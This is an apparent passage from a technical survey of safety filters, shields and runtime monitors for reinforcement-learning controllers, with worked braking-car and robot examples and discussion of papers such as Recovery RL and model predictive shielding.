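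At 9 m the crash is certain, but the discounted value with γ = 0.9 is positive. A monitor that used this value would let the car hold its speed at 14 m, and the car would then hit the wall. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the true value, but learning slows. Reducing an error tenfold takes about 22 updates at γ = 0.9, 230 at 0.99 and 2,300 at 0.999.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues prove that a related equation, which also requires the machine to reach a goal, errs in the cautious direction for every γ. For safety alone, two papers look for an equation that is a contraction and still gives the exact boundary. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the minimum over time with a running cost. For example, if the cost is negative inside the failure set and zero outside, its discounted sum is negative exactly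 when the run enters the failure set, because discounting shrinks each term without changing its sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) has the same aim, and in its numerical experiments the boundary matches the one from Hamilton-Jacobi methods. However, a failure far in the future makes such a sum only slightly negative, and a learned function may not be accurate enough to tell it from zero.

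### The probability of ever failing

The probability of ever failing, P(s), is a pure number between 0 and 1. It equals 1 inside the failure set, and everywhere else it satisfies

P(s) = minₐ E[P(s′)]

where E is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the best action leads to permanent safety 98% of the time, and otherwise to a state from which half of all runs fail. Then P(s) is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. For a fixed policy the equation is the same without the minimum.

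Many safety critics estimate this probability from a signal that is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise. Hsu and colleagues say this tends to make learning slow. A drone that misses a tree by 5 cm produces the same signal as one that stays 50 m away, so the critic learns nothing about danger until a drone crashes. A critic that estimates the worst margin can also learn from near misses.

P also has the parked car's problem. If the car stays where it is, the equation reads P = P, which any number solves. *Learning Safety Critics via a Non-Contractive Binary Bellman Operator* (2024) deals with this by using the fact that a state is either safe or unsafe, with nothing in between. Discounting is a simpler remedy. Outside the failure set, the equation becomes

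P(s) = γ minₐ E[P(s′)]

With a discount factor γ, a run that fails after T steps contributes γᵀ to the score instead of 1. If γ is 0.99 and failure is certain in 300 steps, the score is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A monitor that rejects scores above 0.1 would accept this state, and would first reject a state 229 steps before the failure.

Whether this causes harm depends on how early the machine has to react. If a robot makes 50 decisions a second and can always stop within one second, any failure it can no longer avoid is at most 50 steps away. Its unrecoverable states therefore all score at least 0.6, and the monitor rejects them. But a ship whose controller acts once a second might already be unable to avoid a reef five minutes away. The monitor would have allowed the action that led to this state and would raise the alarm 71 seconds later.

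With γ = 0.99, a score of 0.05 can mean either a 5% chance of failing now or certain failure in 300 steps. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the ship's score to 0.74, which the monitor rejects. Lowering the threshold to 4% also works, but the monitor would then block actions with a 5% chance of immediate failure, a risk the designer was willing to accept.

Discounting shrinks a fixed penalty for failure in the same way. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a penalty that grows during the run. Each step outside the failure set earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a failure at step t brings a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 at the start and about 2,040 at step 300, but its value discounted back to the start is always 100. The discounted rewards collected before the failure add up to less than 100. An irrecoverable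 state therefore has a negative total however far away the failure is, while every safe state has a positive total.

The growing penalty would reach about 2.3 million for a failure at step 1,000, so Sue and colleagues have to limit the length of training runs to keep the numbers bounded. The learned function also needs the time step as an input.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts safe arrival instead of failure. Its value function counts only the system's first arrival at a set of base states, and only if the system has violated no constraint on the way. A later arrival lowers the value and makes the state look less safe than it is, so discounting underestimates safety rather than overestimating it.

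### Expected discounted cost

The expected discounted cost C(s) adds up a cost c for every step:

C(s) = minₐ { c(s, a) + γ E[C(s′)] }

C has whatever unit the designer chooses for c, such as euros of damage or centimetres of overlap with an obstacle. If c is 1 at the first failure and the run ends there, C is the discounted failure probability. But c can also reflect how bad a failure is. Constrained training keeps C under a limit.

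An average can hide the difference between a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. Consider three warehouse robots, each 50 cm from a shelf, with nothing they can do to change what happens next:

- robot A will scrape the shelf at the next step, overlapping it by 1 cm;
- robot B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault at the next step that would send it 1,000 cm into the shelves, and is otherwise safe for ever;
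- robot C will stay 50 cm away for now, but will hit the shelf in 300 steps and overlap it by 20 cm.

Let the cost be the overlap in centimetres, charged once, and let γ be 0.99.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst margin | −1 cm | −1,000 cm | −20 cm |
| Discounted worst margin | −0.5 cm | −990 cm | 47 cm |
| Probability of ever failing | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |
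| Discounted probability of failing | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Expected discounted cost | 0.99 cm | 0.99 cm | 0.98 cm |

Robot B is the most dangerous of the three robots when measured by worst margin, but the safest when measured by probability of failing. Their expected costs are nearly equal. A monitor with a 10% limit on the discounted probability of failing would stop only robot A, whose accident is imminent but the mildest of the three.

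A designer can assign a larger penalty to a severe crash. If the penalty for robot B's crash were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, its expected penalty would be 990. But the designer then has to decide how many scrapes are as bad as one severe crash, and with any finite number, a severe crash is still acceptable if it is rare enough.

### Control barrier functions

The measures so far rate how a run will turn out. A *control barrier function* limits how fast the safety margin may shrink along the way. It is a function h(s) that is zero or positive on a set of safe states, and at each of those states some action must satisfy

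dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh. If h is in metres, κ is a rate per second, and the margin may lose at most the fraction κ of itself per second. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so the machine cannot leave the safe set.

For a controller that acts at intervals of Δt, the condition becomes

h(s′) ≥ (1 − κΔt) h(s)

with κ below 1/Δt. This is an inequality where the worst margin has an equation, so many different functions satisfy it. Most of them certify only part of the recoverable set.

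Let h be the car's worst margin, d − v²/10, and let κ be 1 per second, so that h may lose at most half its value in each half-second step. The car starts 29 m from the wall, where h is 19 m, and holding 10 m/s reduces h by 5 m per step. The barrier filter allows h to drop from 19 m to 14 m and then to 9 m, but not to 4 m, which is less than half of 9 m. It therefore intervenes when h is 9 m and the car is 19 m from the wall, one step before the switching monitor.

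The filter also intervenes more gently because it uses projection instead of handing over to the fallback. It brakes the car at 0.45 m/s² in the first step, then at about 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0 m/s². The switching monitor doesn't brake until 14 m, and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the machine's motion depends linearly on the action, the filter chooses the action at every step by solving a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program.

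Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The distance to the wall, d, does not work because it changes at a rate of −v, and no brake can change the speed instantly. With h = d and κ = 1, a car 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s already breaks the rule, and no action can make it satisfy the rule at that moment.

The Bellman equation implies that V(s) ≤ maxₐ V(s′), so the best action never lowers the worst margin V. This lets V serve as h, and Hsu and colleagues note that V is a valid control barrier function wherever it is smooth enough. But grid methods cannot compute V for large systems, and the other known methods of finding h tend to work only for restricted kinds of machine. The tutorial *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) finds a barrier function for a simplified model of a flying, legged or wheeled robot, then extends it to the full robot.

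### Deterministic, worst-case and random dynamics

If the dynamics are deterministic and the cost is positive inside the failure set and zero outside it, three of these measures agree on which states are safe. The worst margin is zero or more in exactly the states where the probability of failing and the expected cost are both zero. Discounting the probability or the cost does not change this, as long as the threshold is zero. Disagreements come from thresholds above zero, discounting the margin, and chance. In the deterministic case, the worst margin is usually the most useful of the three because it also shows how close the machine will come to failure.

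The worst margin also suits disturbances with known bounds, using the version of the equation that treats the disturbance as an opponent. If the bounds are too narrow, the machine can fail in conditions that the designer ruled out, and if they are too wide, almost no state counts as safe. For example, a robot that must be ready for any movement by any pedestrian may never enter a crowded room, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*.

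Random dynamics are harder to fit into the margin equation. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) puts the average over next states inside the minimum. The method also trains against an adversarial disturbance, and it had near-zero safety violations in simulated control tasks. However, a positive average does not rule out rare failures. If the next state has a value of 5 m with 99% probability and −10 m with 1% probability, the average is 4.85 m, so the current state looks safe despite a 1% chance of failure.

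When noise has no bound, the natural measure is the probability of failure. A normal distribution of wind speeds has no strongest gust, so a drone that must survive every possible gust has no recoverable states. But even a tiny risk at each step adds up over an unlimited time. A machine that runs 50 steps a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step, has a 16% chance of failing within an hour and a 99% chance within a day. Designers therefore often limit the probability of failure per step or over a fixed number of steps. A fixed number of steps needs no discount, because the calculation can start at the last step and work backwards.

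Expected cost suits undesirable random events that are acceptable in small amounts, such as gearbox wear or minor dents. For a machine that has both ordinary variation and unacceptable failures, Oh and colleagues use averages for the reward and bounded disturbances for safety. For example, a delivery drone could minimise its average flight time in typical wind, while its safety filter accounts for the strongest gust in its specification.

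## Whose safety the monitor should measure

A state's safety value depends on which policy acts from then on. In a replacement scheme, that could be the task policy, the fallback policy, the best possible policy, or the mixture of task and fallback that the machine follows. The choice of policy can lead to opposite decisions in the same state, even if the monitor has the exact value for each one.

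Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, define safety under a policy precisely. A state belongs to the *safe set* if it violates no constraint now. It belongs to the *feasible set* of a policy π if π, starting there, stays in the safe set for ever with probability 1:

feasible set of π = {x : Pr(xₜ is safe for all t ≥ 0 | x₀ = x, π acts) = 1}

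A feasible set is the recoverable set of one stated policy. For the braking car at 10 m/s, the feasible set of full braking (5 m/s²) contains every distance of 10 m or more. If the car brakes at 2.5 m/s², it needs at least 20 m. A policy that holds 10 m/s has no feasible distance, because the car always reaches the wall eventually.

Hao and colleagues tested their method on a similar problem, a simulated car approaching a fixed obstacle. They used full braking to find the boundary of the largest feasible set, which contains the feasible set of every other policy. The safety function they learned followed this boundary closely, except in regions rarely visited during training. Their method trains a single policy and has no fallback, but the definition applies to all four candidates.

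### Five monitors for one car

Suppose the car is 16 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the task policy holds that speed, and the fallback is full braking. The monitor from the earlier sections measures the fallback's safety. Holding speed for one step leaves the car 11 m from the wall, and braking needs 10 m, so the monitor allows it. Holding speed for another step would leave only 6 m, so the fallback takes over and the car stops 1 m from the wall.

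Now suppose the monitor only forecasts the task policy's next step and checks for a collision. At 11 m it predicts that the car will be 6 m from the wall, so it lets the action through. At 6 m it predicts 1 m and does the same. It first predicts a collision when the car is 1 m from the wall, and the car then hits the wall at about 9.5 m/s even with full braking.

The candidates are easier to tell apart when the fallback is weaker than the best possible policy. In the next table, the car starts 31 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The fallback brakes at 2.5 m/s² and keeps control until the car stops. One task policy never brakes, and the other holds its speed until the car is 11 m from the wall, then brakes at 5 m/s². Two rows show the task policy's safety, one using a one-step forecast and the other a forecast without a time limit.

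| Policy whose safety the monitor measures | Task policy that never brakes | Task policy that brakes at 11 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task policy, one step ahead | handover at 1 m, crash | no handover, stops at 1 m |
| Task policy, no time limit | handover at 31 m, stops at 11 m | no handover, stops at 1 m |
| Fallback policy | handover at 21 m, stops at 1 m | handover at 21 m, stops at 1 m |
| Best possible policy | handover at 11 m, crash | no handover, stops at 1 m |
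| Mixture | handover at 21 m, stops at 1 m | no handover, stops at 1 m |

The mixture has the best results in both columns, but its value is the hardest to obtain because it depends on the monitor's own future decisions.

### The task policy's safety

A monitor can forecast what the task policy will do, an approach engineers have used in aircraft collision avoidance. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023; retitled *Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reinforcement Learning* in 2024) shows why this approach can fail.

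Their counterexample has three states: A, B and failure. In A, the fallback can keep the machine where it is forever, while the task policy moves it to B. From B, both policies lead to failure. A one-step forecast from A ends in B, which is not a failure, so the monitor lets the task policy act, and the machine can then no longer avoid failure. A two-step forecast would prevent this, but not if there were another state like B between B and failure. For a forecast of any fixed length, a long enough chain of such states causes the same error.

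For the car with full braking, a three-step forecast is long enough at 10 m/s, but at 20 m/s the stopping distance is 40 m and the forecast has to cover five steps. With a five-step forecast at 10 m/s, the monitor would switch to the safer policy up to 10 m earlier than necessary, so no single length suits both speeds.

Removing the time limit causes a different problem. Hao and colleagues prove that if the dynamics and the policy are both deterministic, the policy never leaves its own feasible set. A monitor with an exact, unlimited forecast of the task policy will therefore hand over either immediately or never. It would stop the non-braking car at 3,100 m just as it would at 31 m.

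The task policy's value is more useful when actions are random. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses it to filter the output of a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The value V is the expected safety score of the finished text if the model continues unfiltered. The filter allows only tokens that keep V at or above a threshold c. The paper proves that, at every point the filtered model can reach, its expected safety is at least as high as the unfiltered model's, and so at least c.

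This works because the filtered model draws its replacement tokens from the same model, not from a separate fallback that might arrive too late, and each later use of the filter can only raise expected safety above V. But c is a floor on the average, so an individual text can still be harmful.

### The fallback's safety

Simplex monitors measure the fallback's safety after one more action by the task policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) checks this by simulation while the machine is running. The method requires a set of *invariant states*, from which the fallback is known to stay safe for ever. For the car, these are the states in which it is at rest and has not hit the wall.

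At every time step, model predictive shielding does the following:

1. It simulates the task policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback, checking up to N states in total.
3. If the simulation reaches an invariant state without passing through an unsafe one, the machine executes the task policy's action.
4. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state, or has not reached an invariant state after N checks, the machine executes the fallback's action.

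With full braking as the fallback, the simulation from 16 m from the wall holds its speed until 11 m, then brakes through 6.6, 3.5 and 1.6 m and stops at 1 m, so the monitor allows the action. The simulation from 11 m reaches 6 m, then 1.6 m, and then hits the wall, so the fallback takes over.

A short horizon makes this monitor cautious, but would be dangerous in a monitor that forecasts the task policy. The car needs four braking steps to stop from 10 m/s, so with N = 3 the simulation would always end before the car stopped, and the monitor would overrule the task policy at any distance. If the computer runs out of time, Bastani treats the state as unrecoverable, which is safe because the monitor again overrules the task policy.

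The safety proof is by induction. A state is recoverable if the fallback can drive the machine safely from it to an invariant state within N steps. If the machine is in a recoverable state and the monitor accepts the task policy's action, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has just confirmed this in simulation. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback acts, and the next state is recoverable because it is one step further along a safe path. A machine that starts in an invariant state therefore always stays in recoverable states. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that the simulator reproduces them exactly, and that the sensors report the state correctly.

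The main advantage over a grid is that each check covers a single path. Computing time grows in proportion to N, and a new obstacle only has to be added to the simulation. A precomputed safety value would need extra state variables to describe every possible arrangement of obstacles.

#### Building a fallback for an unstable machine

Bastani builds the fallback from two controllers. A *recovery policy* drives the machine towards a state where it can rest, such as standing upright for a walking robot or hovering for a drone. An *equilibrium policy* then keeps it there. Reinforcement learning can train the recovery policy, because the monitor simulates the policy before relying on it. A bad recovery policy makes the recoverable set smaller but does not affect the proof.

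The equilibrium policy needs more care if the resting state is unstable. A pole balanced on a cart falls at the slightest disturbance, so Bastani stabilises it with a standard linear feedback controller. An optimisation then finds a region around the upright position that the system never leaves under this controller. The region contains all states with V ≤ ε, where V is an energy-like function and ε is the largest bound for which V cannot increase from any state in the region. These states count as invariant.

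In the experiment, a simulated cart had to move to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 8.6°) of vertical. Bastani trained the task and recovery policies on runs of 200 steps and set N to 100. He compared the shielded system with the task policy alone and with a shield that had only the equilibrium policy.

In 200-step runs, the unshielded task policy, the full shield and the shield without a recovery policy were all completely safe. The unshielded task policy moved the cart furthest, followed by the full shield. The shield without a recovery policy hardly moved the cart because it could not leave the small region around the upright position. In 1,000-step runs, the unshielded task policy's probability of safety dropped to essentially zero, while both shielded versions remained at 100%.

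The longer test shows how a policy can fail outside its training conditions even when the physics hasn't changed. But the test still uses only one small simulated machine with four state variables. The region around the upright position comes from a polynomial approximation of the cart's equations, so the proof does not strictly cover the original equations. Bastani considers the approximation accurate enough for safety to hold in practice.

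#### Actions that only the task policy can rescue

The fallback's value can be too cautious when the task policy is more skilful than the fallback. In the earlier table, the monitor overrode the late-braking policy at 21 m, although that policy would have stopped in time. Miller and colleagues give an extreme case by changing one transition in their counterexample so that the task policy takes the machine from B back to A, while the fallback still leads from B to failure.

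The task policy can move between A and B forever without failing. But the fallback can keep the machine safe only in A, so a monitor that measures the fallback's safety always rejects the move to B. If each step by the task policy gives a reward of 1, the return is 1/(1 − γ) when the task policy is always used and 0 with this monitor.

A better fallback helps, as the cart experiment showed, and so can changing what the monitor compares. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses an *advantage*, the difference between the value of the proposed action and the value of what a reference policy would do in the same state. Suppose a car on ice has a 12% chance of crashing whether it takes the proposed action or the fallback's. A monitor with a 10% limit overrules the proposed action without making the car safer. A monitor that uses the advantage computes a difference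 of zero and allows the action.

The method also penalises the learning policy for proposing actions that the monitor overrules. The paper derives safety guarantees for training and deployment, and finds that the remaining performance loss depends on how often the monitor would overrule the truly optimal policy.

### The best possible policy's safety

A monitor that measures the safety of the best possible policy is as permissive as it can safely be. Oh et al. call such a filter *perfect*. It intervenes only if the proposed action would take the machine out of the largest recoverable set, and every safe filter has to reject such an action.

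*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends this idea to requirements about the order of events, such as visiting a charging station before delivering a parcel. If the machine can meet such a requirement at the start, the paper's filter ensures that it will do so under any task policy. The fallback is the optimal policy for the requirement.

The guarantee depends on the monitor using the value of the fallback that will take over. In the table, the monitor used the exact value of the best possible policy, which could stop the car from 11 m, so the monitor let the non-braking car get that close. The fallback that took over was weaker, and the car hit the wall at 6.7 m/s.

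With an exact value function Q(s, a), the best policy is to always take the action with the highest Q. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that this policy ignores the task and that switching to it makes a robot jitter. The paper's filter therefore generates candidate actions, keeps those whose Q is above a threshold, and executes the one closest to the proposed action. In a block-stacking task, it uses 100 candidates from a learned safety policy and 100 randomly altered copies of the proposed action. If no candidate's Q is above the threshold, the robot takes the safety policy's average action.

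A learned fallback policy will rarely be the best possible one, so *FAITH* (2026) trains its critic to estimate how safe the actual fallback is. When the critic updates its estimate for a step from s to s′, it uses the action that the fallback would take in s′, rather than the highest-valued action, which the equation for the best possible policy would use. The critic also trains the fallback to choose safer actions, so the fallback's value should approach the best possible one as both improve. *FAITH* lets the fallback act on some training runs so that the critic doesn't have to judge actions unlike any in its data.

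### The mixture's safety

During a run, the task policy and the fallback share control. The task policy may act for ten steps, the fallback for three, and then the task policy again. The mixture's value includes these future handovers, so it describes the system that will actually run. Under this value, the late-braking car needs no handover, and the non-braking car can continue as long as a later handover will still save it.

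Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, built an early learned system of this kind. Its critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation if the machine takes action a and then continues with the mixture:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if s is a violation and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the mixture takes in the next state. If Q is above a threshold ε, a recovery policy acts in place of the task policy. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with a low Q.

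A critic must be trained on failures before it can predict them. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected data on violations in advance, for example by steering a robot towards the nearest obstacle from many starting points. The data did not need to show how to do the task. The team trained the critic and the recovery policy on this data, then continued to train both while the task policy learned.

During learning, the machine may execute a different action from the one the task policy proposes. Recovery RL stores the outcome with the proposed action rather than the executed one. If the task policy proposes moving a robot arm left into an obstacle and the recovery policy moves it right, the task policy learns that proposing "left" moves the arm right. Without this relabelling, the task policy kept proposing blocked actions and rarely completed the task.

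#### What Recovery RL achieved in 2020

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods that train one policy for both reward and safety. In the six simulated tasks, a point had to move around obstacles or a gripper had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. In the main block task, it had the most successes and the fewest violations when the recovery policy planned with a learned model of the dynamics. A recovery policy without such a model did much worse on the block tasks.

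In another test, Recovery RL controlled a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to bring its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles. The controller saw only images from an overhead camera. The data collected in advance contained 6,000 steps, 649 of which included a violation. Recovery RL scored three times higher than the next best method, but each method had only three runs and the comparison included only two alternatives.

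In the block task, performance dropped sharply without the advance data, but 1,000 recorded steps worked well, compared with the 20,000 used in the main tests. Turning off further training of the critic and recovery policy during the run hurt performance much less.

In the main block task, the recovery policy was already in control when more than 95% of the violations occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but either the handover came too late or the recovery policy was not good enough. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect any of them.

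As in the ship and reef example, discounting limited how early the critic could warn of a collision. On the robot, the discount factor γ was 0.55 and the threshold ε was 0.05. A collision certain to happen in five steps scores 0.55⁵, or about 0.0503, which is just above the threshold. One certain to happen in six steps scores only 0.028.

#### A value that depends on its own use

The mixture's value changes whenever the task policy, the fallback or the threshold changes, so a critic trained before the change estimates the value of the old mixture. This matters especially during learning, because the task policy changes constantly and may start taking risks in states where it used to avoid them.

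A critic's error can also prevent the collection of data that would correct it. In the modified counterexample from Miller and colleagues, the task policy can safely return from B to A. Suppose the critic initially rates that return as dangerous. The monitor then uses the fallback in B, which fails, so the move from A to B looks dangerous too. Once the monitor blocks that move, the machine never visits B again, and the critic's estimate stays wrong unless the advance data cover B.

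*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the safety of the filtered system. It learns a filter that adds a correction to the proposed action. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the corrected action stays within an estimated safe set, and −1/(1 − γ) for leaving it. The filter's value is therefore related to how long the filtered system can run before it fails. A penalty on the size of the correction discourages needless interference.

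### Learning when to switch

Recovery RL learns the critic and both policies. Miller and colleagues keep the two controllers fixed and learn only the switch, which Cao and colleagues describe as a relatively little-studied part of the safety filter. At each step, a neural network chooses between the task controller and the fallback. It receives a reward of 1 for each step taken by the task controller and a large penalty for entering the failure set, so it learns from the long-term results of the mix of controllers it produces.

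The penalty has to be large enough that no amount of reward can make up for a failure. For a system with n states and deterministic dynamics, Miller and colleagues prove that this penalty is sufficient:

p = −r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

where r_max is the highest reward for a single step. A switching rule that depends only on the current state must either fail within n steps or never fail, because after n steps it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself. The failure therefore costs more than r_max/(1 − γ), which is the most that any run could earn. If the best total under the new reward is zero or more, the rule that achieves it is safe and uses the task controller as profitably as any safe rule can. If the best total is negative, no safe switching rule exists.

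With γ = 0.995, a grid of 2,500 states would need a penalty of about 55 million. In the experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum length of a run, 150 or 400 steps, which reduces the penalty to about 424 or 1,485. This is still large enough for any failure within a run of that length, but may not be large enough for later ones.

The penalty must be much larger when the dynamics are random, because the formula then also divides by the probability of the least likely n-step path. If that path consists of 150 events that each have a 1% probability, the penalty has more than 300 digits. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues later studied a wider range of hard requirements, including reaching a goal, in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (2024).

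Miller and colleagues tested the learned switch on simulated vehicles that follow a leader. The baseline computed every state that the task controller could reach over a fixed horizon, and handed over control if any was unacceptable. The table shows the average share of time that each monitor let the task controller act, over 100 runs with random settings.

| Scenario | Learned switch | Reachability baseline |
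| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control on a straight road | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a turning leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among obstacles, in three dimensions | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned switch was more permissive in three of the five scenarios. It also took under 4 ms per decision in the three-dimensional scenario, compared with about 185 ms for the baseline. Using the task controller more did not always improve driving. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the cruise-control switch for staying close behind the leader, it used the task controller only 5.6% of the time but followed slightly more closely, averaging 11.6 m instead of 12.3 m.

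Neither monitor failed in these 100 runs. In separate tests with different starting positions, the baseline had a collision in one of three cruise-control cases, and a simpler simulation-based version had collisions in two. Miller and colleagues see these as realistic examples of switching too late. However, cruise control was the only scenario where the baselines checked a recoverable set, which should have prevented late switches, so the collisions may have had another cause.

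*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a learned switch consistently outperformed a hand-designed rule in a detailed flight simulator. Once the fallback took control, it never gave it back.

The theorem about the penalty applies to the optimal switching rule, which training does not necessarily find. The baseline was more permissive in two scenarios, which shows that the learned rule was not always optimal. Miller and colleagues evaluated the network after each round of training and kept the best of the versions that had been safe in simulation. The evidence that the network is safe is therefore statistical, as it is for a repaired policy.

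## When the constraint is guaranteed to hold

Most proofs that a safety filter works use the same induction as Bastani's proof for model predictive shielding. The machine starts in the fallback's recoverable set, and neither an approved task action nor the fallback can take it out of that set, so it never fails. Bastani's monitor checks a single predicted next state. If the next state is uncertain, the monitor can approve a task action only if every possible next state is recoverable.

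The argument assumes nothing about the task policy, which may be untrained or even adversarial. The guarantee therefore covers training as well as deployment. Krasowski and colleagues state it for runs of a fixed length, where the last state only has to lie outside the failure set. A car therefore counts as safe even if it is 1 m from the wall and heading toward it at 10 m/s when the run ends.

### When a premise is false

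The proof guarantees the constraint only if its premises are true. In each case below, the braking car is moving at 10 m/s, the fallback is full braking, and the monitor assumes the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s².

| Premise | Case in which it fails | Speed at the wall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe start | The driver switches the system on 8 m from the wall | 4.5 m/s |
| Correct model | The road is wet, so the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², and the monitor lets the car get to 11 m | 3.5 m/s |
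| Bounded disturbance | A van hits the car from behind at 11 m and adds 2 m/s | 5.8 m/s |
| Full observation | The sensor reads 15.5 m when the car is 14 m away | 3.2 m/s |
| Timely computation | The check at 14 m finishes half a second late, and the car holds its speed meanwhile | 3.2 m/s |

A filter cannot make an unsafe starting state safe, but it can keep the task policy disabled until the state is recoverable, for example when the car is parked.

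Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be *conformant*, which means it must cover everything the real machine might do, including behaviour that is random or that the engineers don't fully understand. A conformant model can be much simpler than the machine, as long as its errors are on the pessimistic side. If the monitor assumed the car could brake at 4 m/s², it would take over at 16 m and the car would stop in time on the wet road. On a dry road it would brake earlier than necessary.

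The same approach works for a sensor with a known maximum error. If readings can be up to 1.5 m too high, the monitor subtracts 1.5 m from each one. Subtracting does not help with a child hidden behind a parked van, because the sensor gives no reading to correct. A late check is easier to handle. As in model predictive shielding, the fallback acts unless the check finishes in time.

No reasonable bound on disturbances covers every collision that another vehicle might cause. Designers therefore often weaken the requirement to *legal safety*, under which an unavoidable accident caused by someone else does not count as a failure. The proof then holds again, although such accidents can still happen.

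### Shields for rules about sequences of events

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "shield" for such a filter to reinforcement learning. Its method computes the filter from a rough model of the environment and a rule written in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". The rule can concern sequences of events as well as single states.

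One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learning controller tries to save energy within these rules.

The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which an opponent picks the flows within the stated limits and the controller picks the valve position. Each game state records the water level and how recently the valve moved, which gives 602 states. The recoverable set contains the states from which the controller can always obey the rules. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because once the valve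 closes, 3 litres could drain before it may open again.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rules hold as long as the real tank behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some tank that fits the model could then force a violation.

If an observation contradicts the model, the guarantee ends. In the game, every such state counts as a win for the controller, since the shield only has to work where the model is right. From then on, the shield allows every action. A system with a trusted fallback would do better to switch to it when the contradiction occurs.

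### Why a small risk per step adds up

When noise is unbounded, a monitor cannot require that every possible next state be recoverable. It can instead limit risk by letting the task policy act only if the probability of ever failing, with the fallback in control after that action, is at most 1%.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut over an icy ramp, where it falls 1% of the time and is otherwise as safe as before. The monitor allows the first crossing. It also allows the second, because the robot is back in a safe state and the monitor keeps no record of the risk already taken. The probability of at least one fall in 100 crossings is

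1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Over 1,000 crossings it exceeds 99.99%. The limit holds at every step, but nothing limits the total.

Looking further ahead does not guarantee that the constraint will hold. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows an action only if some continuation keeps the risk over the next h steps below a threshold. According to the paper, the machine may still reach a state where no such continuation exists.

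Even a shield that remembers the past cannot always enforce a limit on total risk without overruling some policies that already meet it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example. In effect, a coin toss sends the machine to one of two places, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action only after heads meets the limit, as does one that takes it only after tails. A shield that sees heads cannot tell what the policy would have done after tails. If it allows the fatal action in both places, a policy that always takes it will certainly fail. If it blocks the action in either place, it overrules a policy that was within the limit.

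Therefore, when there is randomness, no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave unchanged every policy that meets the limit. A shield can do both when there is no randomness.

Heck and colleagues build several compromises. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the branches that the machine did not take. It guarantees that the limit holds, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a shield that tolerates no risk would allow. Their optimistic shield assumes the best about those branches. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it does not guarantee that the limit holds.

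Another solution is to decide in advance when each action is allowed, for example by allowing the fatal action after heads but never after tails. Heck and colleagues build shields of this kind from logs of past runs. The shields are safe from the start and become more permissive as the log grows, but they can require a very large log before they allow much.

### A budget for risk

The leak closes if the limits themselves add up to a fixed total. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, build their method on this idea. The designer chooses a total risk ε and divides it into budgets ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … for the successive steps, with

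ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … ≤ ε

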